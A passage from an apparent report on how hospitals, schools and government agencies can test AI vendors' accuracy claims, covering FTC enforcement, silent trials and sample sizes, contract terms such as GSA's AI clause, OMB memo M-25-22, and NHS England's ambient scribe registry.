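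Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argued in the Workado case that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers. Akerlof's model of the used-car market leads to the same conclusion. But a dozen cases in two years will not change most vendors' chances of facing one, and only a few of the 12 involved an accuracy figure that other vendors might now hesitate to copy.

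### Changes of policy since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations and orders from the previous administration and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Even so, within six weeks the agency had finalised its order against Workado and sued Air AI. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, has argued that such cases help the AI market grow by removing companies that damage trust in it.

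The FTC withdrew one order, against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the agency had alleged that the company gave users the means to deceive shoppers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) explains that the settlement banned Rytr from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials. The law firm doubted that the agency could have proved its case. Ferguson had voted against the case, and in December 2025 the FTC reopened the matter and cancelled the order.

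The withdrawal had little effect on claims about accuracy, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not what the company said about it. The agency also kept a narrower version of its legal theory, saying that a company can still be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on their own customers. It then used this theory against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which had supplied Cox with sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. When an institution buys through a reseller, the developer who wrote a false sales pitch may therefore be liable as well as the reseller that delivered it.

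New FTC rules on AI are unlikely. Mufarrige said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking, according to the blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which President Trump had ordered it to write. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television adverts for sugary food in children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked that plan as the work of a "national nanny", and Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

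The proposal makes most sense if a model's unadjusted output is more accurate than its adjusted output, which often isn't the case. Suppose a hospital's model underestimates illness in one group of patients because doctors used to test that group less. If 10% of the group are ill and the model predicts 6%, raising its estimates makes it more accurate. But if illness really is twice as common in one group as in another, forcing the model to flag both equally often would make it less accurate. A buyer can find out whether an adjustment makes a model less accurate only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients in each group.

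The agency's own 1983 test also points to a simpler solution. A vendor that clearly tells buyers that it has adjusted its model, and how, is hard to accuse of deceiving them. Vendors might use the statement as a reason to refuse when hospitals or agencies ask for results by group. That would be a poor excuse, because providing test results does not require anyone to alter an output.

### The 2026 subpoenas

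In autumn 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) includes the agency's confirmation. The subpoenas went out on 14 October and each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). They mainly concern security incidents and safeguards, but also ask for marketing materials and privacy policies.

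The request for marketing materials could matter to firms that choose models by their launch claims. A developer must have evidence before it says its model is safe or rarely makes things up, just as Workado needed evidence before it claimed 98% accuracy. So far the agency has accused neither company of making an unsupported claim, and an investigation of this kind can end without a case.

In 1984 the FTC expected to keep investigations into advertisers' evidence private until they were over, because it thought the public would have little to contribute. The public has more to contribute about AI models, since thousands of firms have tried them on their own work and some have kept the results.

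### Other ways to challenge a claim

State attorneys general can act under their states' laws on deceptive practices, as Texas did over Pieces' hallucination rate. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission began bringing cases against investment advisers who had exaggerated their use of AI. Its job is to protect investors, though a buyer may benefit if such a case exposes a false claim about a product.

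The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, which reviews adverts for accuracy. Companies do not have to follow its recommendations, though regulators and lawyers can cite them. According to Fleischaker, the Division keeps finding AI adverts that promote unreleased features, show demonstrations the product cannot consistently match, and base claims about saved time on users' impressions instead of measurements. METR's first trial with programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be.

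A rival company can sue in federal court under the Lanham Act, which covers false advertising. Unlike a school or hospital, it has staff who understand the technology, money for lawyers and a strong motive to test a competitor's product. A court can order the advertiser to stop and to pay damages. But a rival has little reason to sue over an unsupported accuracy figure if it advertises one itself. Customers cannot use the Lanham Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it protects businesses from harm to their sales or reputation, not buyers who are disappointed with a product. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers are left with their contracts and state law.

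## What would let buyers demand better evidence

Institutions can seldom get their money back after buying a product on a false claim, so they need evidence most before they buy. They can produce some of it themselves. The rest has to come from vendors, when required by a contract or regulation, or from other buyers who share the work of testing.

### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial suits any system that scores or flags people as they arrive, such as a sepsis alarm. A hospital would take these steps:

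1. Before anyone sees a result, write down which patients count as cases, what the vendor claims and how well the system must do for the hospital to buy it.
2. Connect the system to live records and store every score with its time, but show nothing to staff.
3. Keep going until the hospital knows what happened to the last patients in the trial.
4. Pick out the real cases from the records without looking at the scores.
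5. Discard every score from after the illness began. Then repeat the analysis without any score from after a doctor first acted on a suspicion, which is the check that reduced Epic's first sepsis model to guesswork at Michigan.
6. At several thresholds, count the cases caught, the cases missed and the false alerts, in total and for each ward and group of patients.

Wong and colleagues used a variant of this when four health systems moved to the second version of Epic's model. Staff saw the new version's alerts while the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background, so the researchers could compare the two directly. A hospital that already has an alarm can instead keep the old one live and run the candidate silently, so that its patients lose nothing during the test.

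Most of the cost of a trial is staff time, since an engineer has to connect the system and an analyst has to work through the results. Many vendors will not allow the connection without a signed contract, so the buyer can make the trial the first stage of the contract and pay the main fee only after it.

A silent trial tests the model but cannot show whether nurses will respond to its alerts or whether patients will do better. To find out, a hospital can switch on the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare those wards with the ones still waiting.

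Most hospitals say in surveys that they check their models, but Wong and colleagues write that sepsis tools commonly go into use without a test on the hospital's own patients.

### How many patients it takes

How precisely a trial can measure sensitivity depends on how many real cases it includes, and real cases are usually rare. In the four-system study, 7,401 of 227,091 encounters (3.3%) met the criteria for sepsis. At that rate, a hospital has to follow about 3,000 patients to see 100 cases.

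Suppose the system catches 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, but another 100 such patients would probably give a slightly different count. With a measured share *p* and *n* cases, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 9.6 percentage points here. A slightly more exact method gives a 95% range of 50% to 69%.

| Real cases in the trial | Patients to follow at a 3.3% base rate | 95% range if the system catches 60% |
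|---|---|---|
| 25 | 760 | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 12,000 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 57% to 63% |

A hospital needs four times as many cases to halve the margin of error, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Whether 100 cases are enough depends on what the hospital wants to know. If a vendor advertised that its product catches 80% of cases and it catches 60 of 100, that is strong evidence against the claim. Choosing between products that catch 60% and 65% takes far more cases.

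The trial measures the extra work for staff much better, because 2,900 of the 3,000 patients do not have sepsis. At a specificity of 88%, which one of the four systems recorded, those 2,900 patients would set off about 350 false alerts, give or take roughly 35.

A large hospital can collect 100 sepsis cases quickly. The University of Michigan had 1,345 in four months, so it would have needed about nine days. Oregon Health & Science University would have needed about three weeks, and a hospital with 20 encounters a day would need five months.

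These figures assume that a computer can find the cases in the records, as it can for sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. If confirming an illness takes a doctor's judgement, someone has to read the charts, and 3,000 charts at ten minutes each take 500 hours. A hospital can read fewer by checking every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. In the example above, that could mean 408 flagged patients and 600 of the 2,592 others, which would take about 170 hours. The sample would probably include about nine of the 40 missed cases. From those nine, the hospital would estimate a sensitivity of about 60%, but the range would widen to 45% to 77%.

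The system's sensitivity is harder to measure for small groups of patients. Only 198 of the 7,401 people with sepsis in the four-system study were Asian, so a trial with 100 sepsis cases would include about three Asian patients. To find 100 Asian patients with sepsis, a hospital with the same mix of patients would have to follow about 115,000 people, which few hospitals could do alone.

### Writing the test into the contract

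The pass mark of an acceptance test has to allow for chance. If a vendor promises a sensitivity of 60% and the contract requires the product to catch at least 60 of 100 test cases, a product that is exactly as good as promised will fail almost half the time. A sensible vendor will refuse that term.

A pass mark of 55% is fairer. With 100 cases, a product that really catches 60% passes 87% of the time, and one that catches only 50% passes 18%. With 400 cases, the figures are 98% and 3%. A buyer that can't collect 400 cases can use the 55% mark on a smaller test for a provisional purchase and make full payment depend on a longer test.

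A warranty goes further, because the vendor promises a stated accuracy and owes something if the product falls short. The vendor's willingness to offer one also gives the buyer information before any test takes place. Suppose a vendor warrants 80% sensitivity, puts $200,000 at stake and agrees to a test in which the product must catch at least 75 of 100 cases. A product that catches 80% on average will fail about one such test in eleven, so its maker should expect to lose around $18,000, which it can add to the price. A product that catches 60% will fail almost every time, so its maker should expect to lose nearly all of the $200,000. A vendor's refusal to warrant an advertised figure is therefore a reason to doubt it, unless the vendor has a good reason to think that the buyer's data are unusual.

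The contract should state the data and settings for the test, because the vendor can't be held responsible for a hospital that feeds the system incomplete records or ignores the recommended setup. Both sides should also agree in advance who decides what counts as a case, since a dispute about that could invalidate the result.

### When the model changes

Many vendors update their AI several times a year, but a test result applies only to the version tested. Buyers should ask for contract terms that give them early notice of updates, a period when the old and new versions are both available, and the right to cancel or go back to the old version if the new one does worse.

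In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would let the government run its own benchmarks on a vendor's system at any time and require the vendor to supply tools for running them automatically. The vendor would also have to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to any replacement model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor update. If a change made the system noticeably less truthful or worse at its job, the vendor would have to report it within seven days of finding out.

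Companies objected, and GSA revised the clause in June. The new version covered only large language models that process government data, and exempted models embedded in common commercial software, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Vendors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. CGP, a group of government suppliers, still complained in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that the clause departed from normal commercial practice.

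GSA then issued the final clause as a "deviation", a departure from the standing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause includes some changes industry groups had asked for and took effect on 19 October. The final clause, which dates from September, still combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, according to the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Zava recommends that private firms copy this structure into their next renewal, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. The clause is too new to have produced any results.

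The June version's narrower scope would have excluded some of the purchases that have gone wrong, such as a weapons scanner and a sepsis formula, because they are not language models. The protection for trade secrets does buyers little harm, however. A buyer can run every test described so far without seeing the code, and it needs the system's answers far more than the weights.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the product. A hospital with 100 encounters a day would see 3,000 patients, just enough for a trial with 100 sepsis cases. The 15 days for a minor update would yield about 50 cases. A law firm or school that has saved a set of questions and model answers can test the new version on them in a day or two. The first test is expensive because someone has to write the answers. Later tests cost much less, provided the vendor never sees the questions.

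A right to leave is useful only if the contract includes two more terms. The buyer should owe nothing for the period after it leaves, which some of Evolv's schools obtained only through an FTC order. It should also get its data back in a form that another product can read, as GSA's draft required. A hospital whose records are stuck in the old system will probably stay, even if its contract lets it leave.

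The contract should also give the buyer the right to publish results, since some vendors forbid publication. Small buyers will often fail to get any of these terms, but they can ask for wording that a larger buyer has already negotiated, which is harder for a vendor to call unreasonable.

### What the rules oblige vendors to show

Regulations can require disclosure from vendors that would never agree to it in a negotiation. These are the main ones in force or under review for US hospitals and agencies and for England's health service.

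| Rule | What the vendor has to provide | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US health-records rule | Facts about how it developed, trained and validated a predictive tool supplied with certified record software | The hospital, if it looks |
| US federal purchasing memo M-25-22 | Access and time for the agency to test, and details of its own test procedures | The agency that is buying |
| NHS England's registry of AI note-takers | Signed declaration, demonstration videos, a statement on accuracy and bias, and evidence of benefit | Central staff check that nothing is missing; local organisations judge the rest |

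Since the end of 2024, the health-records rule of December 2023 has required companies whose record software is federally certified to let certain users see information about each predictive tool. According to Healthcare Dive, this information covers the tool's value, proper use, known risks and maintenance. According to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, the developer must also describe how it trained and validated the tool. People in the industry call this a "model card".

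Certification checks whether software meets functional requirements but sets no minimum accuracy for a sepsis model. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty to provide a card covers only tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified software. A hospital may therefore get no card for a tool it buys separately.

The model card may soon be dropped. In December 2025 the health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposed cutting back the certification programme. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, eliminating the model card. ASTP/ONC took comments until 27 February 2026, and in late August it still described the rule as proposed. Drummond Group, which certifies health software, advised developers to leave their model cards in place until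 the rule is final.

The office's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The point about utility has some force, since Epic's customers could already see the sepsis model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures before any rule required it, and many kept using the model anyway. But if hospitals rarely act on facts that only customers can see, another possible remedy is to publish those facts, so that researchers, reporters and rival vendors could compare different developers' claims.

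The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB memo M-25-22, 2025) requires much more of the buyer. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, as is AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors.

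Agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep testing, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose data that the vendor can't see and that resemble what the system will process in use. A contract may not stop the agency from sharing test results internally.

Each of these would have helped some of the buyers whose purchases went wrong. The Ontario ministry that bought face matching had only the vendor's reports, and US cities often had no evidence. But the memo lets an agency leave the testing to the vendor, as long as the agency watches closely and gets enough detail to repeat the test "if practicable". And OMB only encourages agencies to demand that a new version meet a performance standard before it goes live, or that the vendor restore the old version if it fails.

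The memo also doesn't require agencies to publish or share their results. It sets up an online collection of tools and contract language, but only for the executive branch. A hospital or city considering the same product therefore can't learn what a federal agency found, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether the memo has improved purchases.

### England's guidance on note-takers

NHS England began with advice, publishing *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. In the second version, it tells hospitals and family doctors to ask the supplier for evidence of accuracy, including the rates of errors and omissions that clinicians found. Omissions were the most common failing in Ontario's test of AI scribes, and few vendors advertise a rate for them.

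Local organisations are also supposed to check that the product works for patients with different accents, and they must collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's. Pilots may last up to four months, so that nobody can avoid the safety requirements by extending a pilot indefinitely. Four months is enough time for a useful test. If ten clinicians each compared two notes a week with the recording, they would check about 340 notes, and finding no serious errors would rule out a serious-error rate above roughly 1%.

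To join the guidance's companion list of suppliers, a company submits about ten items, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), including prices, a document on the model's accuracy and bias, reports or case studies showing benefit in the health service, a signed declaration, and a recorded demonstration of up to three minutes for each feature. Central staff check that the file is complete, normally within two weeks.

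NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which had 30 suppliers in October 2026, states that local organisations are responsible for all assurance. Suppliers vouch for themselves, as in the first stage of Ontario's tender, and no central body runs the products on a test recording. NHS England is much franker about this than Ontario, because it says that it endorses none of the suppliers, whereas Ontario told doctors that its list took the guesswork out of choosing. Hundreds of organisations in England are still left to repeat the same tests on the same 30 products, or to skip them.

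Until July 2026 a supplier also had to register its product as a low-risk medical device to join the registry. Then the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, decided that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) does count a scribe as a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even when it only transcribes or summarises. Vendors therefore have a reason to promise less, because an ambitious claim can make their product subject to regulation.

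The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that responsibility for mistakes will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products may face different rules because of how their makers describe them. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* say doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

The change removed less testing than these objections suggest. Only devices in higher classes need certification by an outside body, so a low-risk registration rested largely on the maker's own word. Registration did bring a legal duty to watch for problems after the sale, and losing that duty is more serious. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter issued the same day, the health service and the regulator told boards to secure similar protection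 by contract. Contracts should give boards the right to monitor performance, audit the supplier and deal with changes, including updates to the AI model. A large hospital group can negotiate those rights, but a family doctor's practice probably can't.

### Testing together

A small independent hospital with no analyst and 25 sepsis cases a year will not run the trial described above, but it can still learn something if others have done most of the testing.

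One proposal is the assurance laboratory, an independent body that tests AI products on data from several institutions and reports the results. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of them in 2024. If 50 hospitals shared the 500 hours of chart reading in the earlier example through such a laboratory, each would contribute ten hours.

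A laboratory's average would not be enough, though, because the same sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different sites. Hospital networks can deal with this by having each site run the same analysis on its own patients, as four health systems did in the study by Wong and colleagues. No patient data left any site, and the study reports the results side by side. A small hospital can find the site most like itself, start from that site's threshold, and run a short check of its own.

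Even 25 cases can reveal a bad mismatch. If a system detects only a third of cases, as Epic's first model did at Michigan, it has about one chance in 200 of detecting 15 or more out of 25. So a hospital that sees it detect 15 can be fairly confident that the system's sensitivity there is not that low, though it won't know the sensitivity to within ten points.

Networks organised as research projects are slow. The four-system results appeared more than three years after Epic released the second version of its model. Approvals, analysis and publication take up much of the time. A permanent network that ran the same program every month and posted the results could report on a new version within weeks.

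Public evaluators already do this for some technologies. For example, buyers could have checked IntelliVision's claims against the US standards agency's published tests of face recognition software. No comparable public body tests hospital alarms, weapons scanners or school chatbots across the market.

In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, pays independent evaluators to run randomised trials of teaching methods and software. One trial, published in December 2024, involved 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools. Those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time preparing lessons than the comparison group. A panel of teachers who did not know which group had produced which materials saw no clear difference in quality. The trial does not show whether pupils learned more, but it is far better evidence than a survey of satisfied teachers. It tested a general chatbot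 with a guide, so a company selling its own lesson planner can't claim the result for its product.

How far buyers can trust a test depends partly on who pays for it, as the evaluations of Evolv's scanner and of legal research tools showed. A vendor that can choose its laboratory can also try several until one passes its product. If each of five laboratories independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a poor product, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will.

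Laboratories can reduce this problem by announcing each test before it starts and publishing every result, including those for products that vendors later withdraw. Fees should not depend on the outcome. Having buyers or a public body pay would be better still, but voluntary contributions may run short because a hospital can read the published results without contributing. Public money or a small charge on every purchase would avoid that shortfall.

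### What waiting costs

Vendors and doctors can fairly object that testing delays useful products. In Michigan, over about ten months, Epic's first model flagged 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or around 18 a month. If nurses had acted on every alert, a one-month silent trial would have delayed treatment for about 18 patients. It would also have spared staff about 600 false alerts and given the hospital about 250 sepsis cases, when it needed only 100 to see how many the model missed.

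The delay is a drawback, and a greater one if the product works and saves lives. But it is short in a large hospital and doesn't harm patients where an older alarm stays on. A small hospital needs five months, which is harder to justify and is another reason to share the testing.

Many purchases need very little of this. A tool that suggests headlines can go into use after an afternoon's trial, because the person using it can see its mistakes. The federal memo makes a similar distinction by putting extra demands on "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health, safety, rights or access to services. A buyer can use the same test to decide when a month's wait is worthwhile.

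### Questions for a vendor

A school board member or a clinic manager can't check a statistical method, but they can ask for facts that a vendor will have only if somebody tested the product. A vendor with evidence could answer the first question below in one sentence, such as "We followed 3,000 patients, 100 had sepsis and we missed 40."

- **How many real cases were in your test, and how many did you miss?** A vendor that offers only a percentage may have tested very few cases, or none that resemble the buyer's.
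- **What counted as a case or an error, and who decided?** The answer shows whether a "severe hallucination" or a "detected weapon" means what the buyer thinks it means.
- **Who ran the test, who paid for it, and may we phone them?** A phone call would have revealed that one of the bodies Evolv cited does not do such testing.
- **Which version did you test, and will we get that one with the same settings?** Llama 4's users could not download the model that had placed second.
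- **At a place like ours, how many alerts or wrong answers would staff deal with in a week, and how many would they never see?** The vendor needs the buyer's base rate to answer, so a good one will ask for it.
- **Which customers have stopped using it, and may we speak to one?** Current customers may never have noticed the product's misses.
- **Will you put the figure in the contract, let us test it on our own cases before we pay, and let us publish the result?** A vendor may have sound reasons to refuse part of this, but if it refuses all of it, the buyer will bear the cost of any error in the figure.
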